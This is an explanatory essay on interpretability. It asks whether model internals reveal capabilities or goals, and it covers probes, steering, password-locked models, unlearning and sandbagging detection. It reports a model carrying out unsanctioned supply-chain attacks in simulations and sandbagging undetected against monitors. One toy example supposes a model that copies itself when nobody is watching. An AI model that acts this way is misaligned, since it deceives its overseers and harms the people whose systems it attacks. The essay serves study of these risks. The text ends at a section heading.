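# Whether a model's internals reveal its capabilities or its goals more clearly

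## What does it mean to read a capability or a goal inside a model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. A model such as a chatbot is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, set by a training process, that turns an input into an output through many steps of arithmetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability researchers examine those mechanisms directly, hoping to learn, among other things, what a model can do and what it aims at.

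One question about the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is whether it could write a working cyberattack. A related question about its goals is whether it would launch one without anybody's permission.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives its success rates on challenges built around real software and hardware as 63% on the easy ones, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol,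 had success rates of 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

It is harder to establish what a model would do than what it can do. OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true because the tests put the model in different situations. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

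Evaluators need to know both a model's capabilities and its goals because harm can come from misuse or misalignment. OpenAI cites both risks as reasons for Astra's extra safeguards. A criminal can misuse a capable model that has no harmful aim of its own, so limits on access depend on knowing what the model can do. A misaligned model causes harm unprompted, and its abilities only limit how much damage it can do. A test of ability can also produce evidence about conduct. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks it uses to test cyber skills. It discovered that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during this routine exercise.

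Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one doesn't show that the ability is absent. The prompt may have been clumsy, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without detection. A model's good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence about its goals, because the model may recognise the test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore says that the tasks that most need a look at internals include verifying that a capability is absent and identifying intents that the outputs hide.

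### Capability, propensity and goal

A capability is what a model would succeed at if it tried under suitable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Evaluators try to close the gap between them through elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping the model to show what it can do.

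A propensity is what a model tends to do, given the incentives and cues of its situation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) benchmarks four propensities, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in these propensities led to predictable differences in task performance. So even an ordinary test score reflects both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

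A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, across varied circumstances. Saying that a system has a goal is a stronger claim than saying it has a propensity. If a chatbot flatters its users, that alone shows only a propensity. To show that it has the goal of winning their approval, one would want to see it stop flattering a user who dislikes flattery and do something else that pleases them. Philosophers disagree about whether abilities and goals are different kinds of thing, and some of that disagreement carries over to machines.

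### What researchers look at, and with what

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it processes every input, and they stay fixed from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change when a word of the prompt changes. In the transformer, the design behind current chatbots, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers for each piece of text. Researchers call this list the residual stream and take many of their readings from it.

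A list of numbers is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept, trait or state. They use directions because single entries ("neurons") often respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that works in some settings. There is good evidence for it for some concepts, but there are also well-documented counterexamples, such as concepts that lie along a curved surface.

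A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They label a few hundred or a few thousand examples, such as true and false sentences, and fit the probe to tell them apart. Fitting the simplest kind, a linear probe, means finding one direction in activation space and a cut-off along it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to name the property in advance. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and using too many non-zero entries, which pushes it to describe each activation with only a few of them. Each position in the list is a candidate feature, and a person or another model then has to guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most. Barez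 and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Steering does not change the weights.

### A reading worked by hand

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for refusal. She records activations on requests the model refuses, which average (2.2, 1.4), and on requests it answers, which average (1, −0.2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1.2, 1.6), a vector of length 2. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

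A new request arrives, and its activation is h = (3, 1). The reading along v is the dot product:

h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

On the same scale, refused requests average 2.44 and answered requests average 0.44. A probe with its cut-off halfway between, at 1.44, would therefore group the new request with the refused ones.

To steer towards refusal, the researcher adds αv to h, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation becomes (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6), and the reading rises to 4.6. The increase equals α because v has length 1.

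To remove the direction, she subtracts from h the part of it that lies along v:

h − (h·v)v = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

The new reading is 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so a linear probe along v no longer detects anything. The model then continues computing from the altered activation, and the researcher checks whether it still refuses. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues built refusal directions in real models from a difference of averages like this one, and Barez and colleagues report that adding or removing such directions can strongly change refusal.

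### Three senses of "legible"

People who call a property legible inside a model may mean any of three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

In the weakest sense, a property can be read if it is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the property is causally used, meaning that the model's later computation draws on that information, so changing it changes the output. In the last sense, the reading is predictive in new conditions, meaning that someone who has it can say how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network to include using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", along with other practical goals such as control.

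A property can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a network whose internal state has two parts. One part holds a good model of the world, but the rest of the network uses only the other part. The same would be true of the two-number example if the model's later layers responded only to the direction u = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v.

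| Activation | Reading along v (the probe) | Reading along u (what later layers use) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 1) | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Steered with α = 2: (4.2, 2.6) | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Direction v removed: (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | 1.8 |

The probe works, but steering along v does not change the output, because the only number that later computation uses stays at 1.8. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model relies on v. The same problem can arise in real models, because they have thousands of dimensions, and a linear map can often pick out a simple fact that the network never uses.

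Li and colleagues give an example of a reading that passes both tests. In a 2017 experiment, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one neuron tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one, so the network used the information. But the neuron affects only this aspect of the output and does not generally determine which character comes next.

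A reading that passes the causal test may still fail the predictive one. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and even a successful intervention may work through an unintended pathway. A reading can also predict behaviour well without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. Prediction in new conditions usually matters most to an evaluator deciding whether to release a model, and it is also the hardest to check.

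### The two arguments

There are two arguments for expecting a difference in how easily capabilities and goals can be read inside a model. No known author defends either in quite the bare form given here.

The argument that capabilities are hard to read:

- C1. A capability is a fact about what a model would achieve under suitable conditions, and those conditions may not hold at present.
- C2. Activations record only the computation on the present input, so an ability that the input does not call on need leave no trace in them.
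- C3. When a model does use an ability, the computation spreads across many components and many steps, so no single direction stands for the whole.
- C4. Probes and steering work with one direction, or a few, at a time.
- Conclusion: capabilities are hard to read from activations.

The argument that goals can be read:

- G1. A system that pursues a goal selects its actions by that goal, so some representation of the goal is active while it chooses.
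- G2. Models represent many high-level concepts and traits as directions in their activations, and goals are among them.
- G3. Researchers can locate these directions, and changing one changes the behaviour that the goal explains.
- G4. The same reading goes on predicting behaviour when circumstances change.
- Conclusion: goals are legible in all three senses.

Some evidence supports parts of each. Barez and colleagues note that the computations behind complex behaviours may be distributed across a model's components and interact over long stretches of generated text, which is most of C3. They also treat successful steering along single directions as evidence that some concepts are represented linearly, which supports G2 and G3, at least for those concepts.

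If both arguments succeed, goals are easier to read than capabilities. But the two arguments are in tension. By definition, a goal guides action across varied circumstances, most of which do not hold at the moment of any one reading. If C1 and C2 make an unused ability hard to find, the same reasoning seems to apply to a goal that is not currently guiding action. G1 is meant to show that goals are different, but it applies only to goals the model is acting on right now. A goal that stays dormant until some rare condition occurs, the kind evaluators worry about most, might be as hard to find in activations as an unused skill.

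C2 also has a gap. It concerns activations, but an ability the model isn't using must still be stored somewhere in the weights. C2 is therefore a stronger objection to probes than it would be to a method that could read weights directly. Much of G2's appeal comes from traits like refusal, and it is a big step from traits to goals. Refusal is a habit of response, so a researcher who finds the direction that controls it learns little about whether a model that breaks into a computer is pursuing some further outcome.

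## Are capabilities dispositions and goals inner states?

According to C1, a capability is a fact about what a model would do, whereas G1 defines a goal as something active inside the model while it chooses. If both are right, capabilities and goals are different kinds of thing, and it would not be surprising if one were easier to read from the model's internals than the other.

Philosophers call a property like the one in C1 a disposition, which is a matter of what a thing would do under certain conditions. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if somebody hit it hard enough. Under G1, a goal is more like the glass's shape, which anyone can see without breaking the glass. Both halves of this contrast are open to doubt.

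### What a model can do if it tries

On a simple account of ability, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, such as a particular prompt and set of tools. This account allows for clumsy prompts, since a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another. But it counts too many things as abilities. Suppose someone tells a chatbot to answer "73" to everything and then asks it for 48 + 25. The chatbot will reliably give the right answer without doing any addition. A model that has memorised the answers to a test raises the same problem on a larger scale.

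Philosophers have dealt with this by adapting an older theory of human ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century: a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The version for AI models is the conditional analysis of model abilities:

A model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which, across many test questions, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

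The clause about the best explanation stands in for "trying" without requiring consciousness or a will. An evaluator can check it by testing whether the output changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same otherwise. If she replaces 48 with 49, a model that is adding will answer 74, while a model obeying the instruction will still answer 73. If she asks for "the sum of 48 and 25" instead, the adding model will still answer 73, but a model that picks random numbers between 70 and 80 probably won't.

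The evaluator then discards the outputs that don't count as attempts and calculates the success rate among the rest. If a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions, attempts the other 60 and gets 57 right, its score on an ordinary benchmark would be 57%, but its success rate on the questions it attempted is 57/60, or 95%. If it had attempted only three questions and got them all right, its 100% success rate would be very weak evidence of its ability.

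This way of counting helps explain some facts about chatbots. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. That is why a clever prompt can bring the harmful behaviour back. Sandbagging also counts as a failure to try. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, makes its attempts more successful.

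The analysis of a capability as "if the model tried to do X, it would succeed" faces an awkward case. If training were so thorough that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt X, the conditional might still be true, yet most people would say the model had lost the ability. Defenders can add that the model must have a real chance of producing some action that would typically lead to X if attempted.

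A claim about capability therefore depends on a claim about aims. An evaluator who says that a model can't do X needs some reason to think that the model was trying to do X when it failed. This aim concerns only one answer on one occasion, so it falls well short of a goal that the model pursues across varied circumstances. Even so, changing the inputs can't always reveal it, because two aims can produce the same outputs under every change, and in a task like translation almost any change to the input matters. Evaluators may then have to look inside the model for signs of trying. If they found any, they would be using internal evidence of an aim to help establish a capability.

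### Propensities as dispositions

Another account does without trying altogether. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions with the same form:

p(v | π, θ)

A disposition can be written as the probability of v given π and θ. Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving a correct answer, π is the properties of the context that affect this behaviour, and θ is the hidden properties of the system that combine with the context to produce it. To measure a disposition, the evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes. The measurement is the whole curve, so a single average score can't replace it.

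Capabilities and propensities differ in which part of the context an evaluator varies to measure them. For a capability, the evaluator varies the task demands, which make the behaviour easier or harder. In arithmetic, these might include the number of steps and digits. For a propensity, the evaluator varies the incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to behave that way. If the behaviour is giving disallowed advice, the incentives might include how well the user justifies the request and whether there are signs that someone is monitoring the conversation.

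Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's arithmetic accuracy follows the S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^(π − θ)), where π is the number of steps and θ is 5. Suppose also that its tendency to give disallowed advice follows the mirror image, p = 1/(1 + e^(θ − π)), where π is now the strength of the user's justification on a ten-point scale and θ is again 5.

| π | Probability of a correct answer | Probability of disallowed advice |
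|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each column describes what the model would do, and neither says anything about what it is doing now.

Real propensities may have curves of another shape, because a model can have too much of one as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models this by multiplying two S-shaped curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

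Here θ is the strength of the propensity, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the model tends to succeed, a sets how steep the edges are, and A scales the peak to 1. Suppose a model that likes the colour red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight liking for red leads it to pick the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can like red much more and still choose correctly. As b₂ goes to infinity, the last factor and A both go to 1, leaving the standard formula for a capability, so a capability is the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success. Capability and propensity measurements together also predicted the models' behaviour better than either alone.

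### Does a disposition have to be hidden?

According to Voudouris and colleagues, measuring dispositions is "logically independent" of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's internal mechanisms. An engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass breaks. Similarly, an evaluator can find the number of steps at which a model's arithmetic starts to fail without knowing the cause.

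That point concerns what measurement requires, and the internals can still be informative. They also hold that every disposition has a causal basis, meaning properties of the system that, together with the context, produce the behaviour. The basis is the material in a glass, and the weights and architecture in a model. Someone with a good theory of materials could examine a glass and estimate how hard a blow it would survive, without breaking it. So C1 alone gives no reason to think that capabilities are unreadable. It shows only that reading them requires a theory connecting the model's internals to what would happen under other conditions.

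Such a theory is a long way off. Voudouris and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet know which features of a maths problem make it hard for a language model, or which cues most strongly prompt deception. Their examples, about arithmetic and honesty, are sketches without data. They hope that evaluators can estimate dangerous abilities by measuring harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, but this also depends on knowing which similarities matter.

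It also matters which system has the disposition. A fragile glass in a padded box is still fragile, although the glass and box together may survive a fall. Similarly, a model may be able to write harmful text even if filters prevent the product built around it from delivering any. Interpretability researchers study the model, so their findings alone can't establish what the product will do.

### Why an active concept is not yet a goal

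According to G1, goals are represented inside the model. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) argues that finding an AI system's goals means finding its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow". A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

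Current tools are better at finding concepts than propositions, and knowing which concepts are active doesn't show how the model combines them. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the proposition doesn't show the model's attitude toward it. A model that represents a war breaking out might believe that the war has started or be trying to start it, and these call for very different responses from the people monitoring the model.

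A probe has trouble crossing the second gap because training it requires labelled examples. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect, for instance, whether a particular square held a black tile. The researchers could label their examples because they knew where the tiles were. Usually nobody has such labels for a model's goals, so Chalmers thinks it isn't obvious how to extend the method to them.

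Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled data at the start, but someone still has to interpret the features they find. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that people can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. The feature may therefore mark a habit of behaviour, and showing that the model has an explicit goal of being sycophantic would take more evidence. He leaves open that some features represent attitudes, but his distinctions add to the doubt about G2's step from traits to goals.

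Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as it works. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He considers this a long-term project.

Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from "dispositional" ones, which are inactive but can become active. The second kind are also commonly called "standing" attitudes, which avoids confusion with dispositions in general. For example, a sleeping person still has the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode standing ones. He gives this as a rough correspondence and reports no experiment to establish it, but it fits how models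 work, since the weights stay in place after a conversation ends.

G1 concerns only occurrent goals. Whether standing goals are also inner states depends on what a goal is, which philosophers have long debated as the question of what a desire is.

### Two theories of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the action-based theory of desire as the most widely held. In its more careful form, to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p. Alvarez reports in *Desires, Dispositions and the Explanation of Action* that most philosophers today take desires to be dispositional states.

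The best argument for treating wanting as a disposition is that it explains why people usually try to get what they want, and why they can want something without trying to get it. Trying to get something is the plainest sign of wanting it, but a woman who craves a mango and can't face going to the shop still wants one. The mention of belief helps to exclude tics. Someone with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she isn't disposed to do whatever she thinks will make her stutter.

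A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) supports the same approach. It imagines Rudolfo, an alien who lands on Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and follows American football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. It seems just as natural to say that he wants his team to win. If so, his insides matter only because they produce the right pattern of behaviour.

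On this theory, goals are as counterfactual as capabilities, and both are defined in terms of trying. A capability is what a model would achieve if it tried, and a goal is what it would try to achieve if it believed it had a way to do so. A model can have either while doing nothing related to it, so C1 applies to goals as well.

Dennis Stampe challenged the theory with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and is so nervous about it that she serves that way. She fits the definition but doesn't want to double fault. Defenders can reply that a desire has the function of producing such actions, and a nervous belief doesn't. For AI, this reply means that a disposition to bring about an outcome isn't always enough for a goal. But it leaves goals just as dispositional in the cases that worry evaluators, where a system would pursue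 an outcome by whatever means it had.

The representational theory holds that having an attitude requires an internal representation that has the right content and plays the right role in thought and action. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske developed it mostly for belief. Fodor's best-known argument is that the ability to think one thought normally comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, and the natural explanation is that both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. The argument also applies to goals. A robot that can aim to put the red block on the blue one can presumably aim to put the blue block on the red one, and it would be odd if these were two unrelated dispositions. If goals do have reusable parts, a researcher could find those parts inside the system.

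Most philosophers of mind accept the main elements of the representational view of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whereas the most popular theory of desire is dispositional. If both views are right, interpretability researchers should expect more success in finding what a model believes than what it wants.

Timothy Schroeder, building on Dretske, holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive learning from reward. He argues that a single brain system, which releases dopamine and controls this kind of learning, underlies the many effects that people associate with desire. Taken strictly, his theory implies that a language model whose weights have stopped changing has no desires, however purposefully it acts. An evaluator would still worry about the purposeful action, so the theory is of limited help in deciding what to look for.

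Both Daniel Dennett and Fodor have discussed a chess program that raises more problems for the representational theory. The program's many specific strategies together make it bring its queen out early in almost every game, but nothing in it represents "get the queen out early". If the program therefore lacks this goal, searching for representations will miss a very regular pattern in its play. If it has the goal anyway, it does so because of its pattern of behaviour, which supports the dispositional theory over the representational one. One could also say that the program has only a propensity, not a goal, unless it would find new ways to free its queen when the usual ones were blocked. On any of these views, a researcher can't assume that every stable pattern of behaviour comes with a matching representation.

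A program could represent the queen in the middle of the board as part of a forecast or a plan, so a representation's content doesn't make it a goal. The representation belongs to a goal if it would steer the program's moves towards that outcome, even if the program's other information changed. The representational theory therefore gives researchers something to locate, but to confirm that it is a goal, they still have to find out what the system would do with it.

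### Measuring effort against ability

Capability claims depend on claims about trying, and there is a dependence in the other direction too. If a model does badly at a task, it may have put little effort into the goal or it may simply lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as follows:

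GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A value of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore get a 1 on a task it performs badly. A value above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

The tests took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error, so a careful model would measure several times. The researchers also tested each model's ability to estimate heights separately, then simulated the towers it would have built with the same accuracy.

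Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulation gives 17, and the model's real towers average 16. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5.

In early 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since overtaken. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating the blocks' heights was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them. Two of OpenAI's models were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which arrangement to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its abilities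 allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved blocks. The method also measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. If developers have trained a model to keep its answers short, a low score may reflect that competing aim.

The method is also circular, because the researchers need to know a model's ability to measure its effort, but can measure its ability only if they know it made an effort. The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one, because otherwise the small task wouldn't show what the model can do. Suppose the model in the example also took too few measurements when estimating heights was its only job, so that the simulation gave 16.2 centimetres instead of 17. Its goal-directedness would then come out as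 1/1.2, or 0.83, and it would look more committed because it had made too little effort on the small task as well. Evidence from inside the model could break this circle if it revealed effort independently of the score.

### Occurrent and standing states

Both goals and capabilities can be occurrent or standing states. An ability in use is not occurrent in quite the same sense as a judgement, but it too is happening now.

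| | Active now | Inactive now |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The aim guiding the current action | A lasting goal whose occasion hasn't come |
| Capability | A skill in use | A skill the present input doesn't call for |

Someone who can examine only activations has a chance of finding what is in the middle column, but much less chance of finding what is in the right column. Whether they can find something depends more on its column than on its row.

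But the columns don't correspond exactly to readable and unreadable, because an inactive state may still be readable from the weights. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues traced a language model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to certain middle layers, then edited the model so that it placed the tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when a prompt began with Rome and asked for its tower, the model didn't supply the Eiffel Tower, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a full belief.

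Standing goals may be even harder to find, because it isn't clear that there is always something to find. Some philosophers think that a standing desire is only a disposition to produce occurrent desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Nora, who notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen and is delighted. A standing desire to know what tea is available to her seems to explain why she notices it, and a standing desire to try new kinds seems to explain her delight. This suggests that such desires are real states that have effects. A model might have a stored goal of this kind, or it might have only machinery that would produce the goal in the right circumstances. In the second case, finding the goal in advance would mean predicting what that machinery would do, which is the same problem as finding an unused skill.

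An active goal also doesn't have to be the one that controls behavior. A person who gets up and makes breakfast may still be longing for bed, and that desire is occurrent even though the person isn't acting on it. A researcher who detects a goal in a model's activations would need to know how it ranks against the model's other goals before predicting what the model will do.

Capabilities and goals may still differ in one way when both are active. Playing a long chess combination takes many separate calculations, while the aim of winning the queen can stay the same from the first move to the last. If models represent their current aims in a similarly steady and compact form, those aims should be easier to read than the skills that serve them.

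## Why might an ability leave no trace in activations?

Abilities may be hard to read from a model's activations for three reasons. The model may not be using the ability, the ability may depend on many steps going right, or different networks may have the same ability through different mechanisms. Only some of these reasons apply more to abilities than to goals.

### An ability behind a switch

One artificial neuron is enough to show how an unused ability can leave no trace. Suppose a unit in a network computes

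a = ReLU(x + 10t − 10)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here x is a whole number from 0 to 9, such as the answer to a sum. The trigger t is 1 if a certain phrase appears in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The network prints the value of a.

Without the trigger, the unit computes ReLU(x − 10). Since x is at most 9, x − 10 is at most −1, so a is always 0. With the trigger, the 10s cancel and a = x, so the network prints the right answer.

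A second network is identical except that its weight on t is 0 instead of 10. It computes ReLU(x − 10) whether or not the phrase appears, so it can never print the answer.

| Input | Network with the ability | Network without it |
|---|---|---|
| x = 7, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 7, t = 1 | 7 | 0 |

The two networks differ only in one weight, and on every untriggered prompt they have the same x, t, sum going into the ReLU and a. A probe's output depends only on the activations, so any probe gives the same output for both networks on these prompts, however sophisticated it is and however many untriggered examples it has.

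The same derivation works if the unit represents a goal instead of an ability. Suppose x measures how good an opportunity the model has to copy itself to another computer, t is 1 when nobody is monitoring it, and a is how strongly it acts to copy itself. While somebody is monitoring the model, a is 0, and the model's activations match those of a network with no such goal. The argument is sound, but it is not a reason to expect a dormant goal to be easier to read from activations than a dormant ability.

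Real switches may turn on partially. Suppose a prompt that resembles the trigger gives t = 0.5. With x = 8, the first network computes ReLU(8 + 5 − 10) = 3 and the second still gives 0, so this prompt is enough to tell them apart.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use this kind of leak in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They fine-tune a public model (train it further) until it reproduces a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary computation, but nothing about behaviour that those prompts don't set off. The researchers then look for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ. One suspect recited a Voldemort quotation whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. On one measure of difference, prompts that set this off scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and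 near misses scored about 4. An auditor using this method has to try something close to the trigger, but doesn't have to guess it exactly.

### Locked and unlearned abilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, criticising faulty code, answering multiple-choice questions and a toy task of applying functions in sequence.

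Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been in the weights before fine-tuning. Demonstrations from one subject could also unlock performance in others, even when each subject had a different password.

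Without good demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and recovery was less reliable. It worked well for code but much less well for maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Small models locked from the start of training also needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password is a simple condition, and that abilities hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways.

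Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something, such as how to build a weapon. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it removes the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing one date barely helps a model guess another, so any large recovery on the test facts had to come from information still in the weights.

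Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy on knowledge from the model's original training, with all three unlearning methods. But recovery was below 35% for two of the three methods when the facts were invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. They also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31% on four-option questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

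Whether a probe could have found the hidden knowledge depends on where the block occurs. If earlier layers work out the answer and a later one keeps it out of the output, a probe on the earlier layers can read it. But if the block stops the model from working out the answer at all, the activations won't contain the answer for a probe to read.

Probes miss suppressed knowledge in some models but find it in others. The unlearning method RMU disrupts a model's activations on harmful prompts. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on models treated this way, even though jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) can still bring the knowledge out. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), by contrast, a probe read a suppressed secret perfectly from an edited model. In the same study, one step of training on the secret was enough to bring it back, although that step could have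 partly retaught it.

More recent work mostly confirms that unlearning is shallow. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the tested methods withstood fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few samples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but only if they were related to the topic. However, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a newer technique, and less knowledge came back even when the models had initially forgotten the same amount. The 88% figure therefore applies to methods from 2024, and better ones may remove more.

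Internal evidence can also give some idea of how much unlearned knowledge a model will regain. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 models that had gone through unlearning. Models whose internal structure had changed more on the target topic tended to regain more knowledge after retraining (correlation 0.65). The sample was small, and some models regained little only because unlearning had ruined their general performance.

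A model that holds back on a question still processes it, so its activations may show that it is holding back. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, gave four models the same questions with two prompts, an honest prompt telling them to answer correctly and a sandbagging prompt giving them an incentive to answer wrongly. They measured which attention heads (components that move information between words) varied together across questions. In all four models, groups of heads that worked together under the honest prompt were less connected under the sandbagging prompt. Switching off the heads that lost the most connection recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads did on average, and lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage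 points.

The comparison needs an honest condition, which an auditor who doesn't know the password may not have. It still narrows C2. An ability may leave no trace when the input doesn't call for it, but that is harder to conclude when the model suppresses the ability while working on a question that needs it.

### Small errors over a hundred steps

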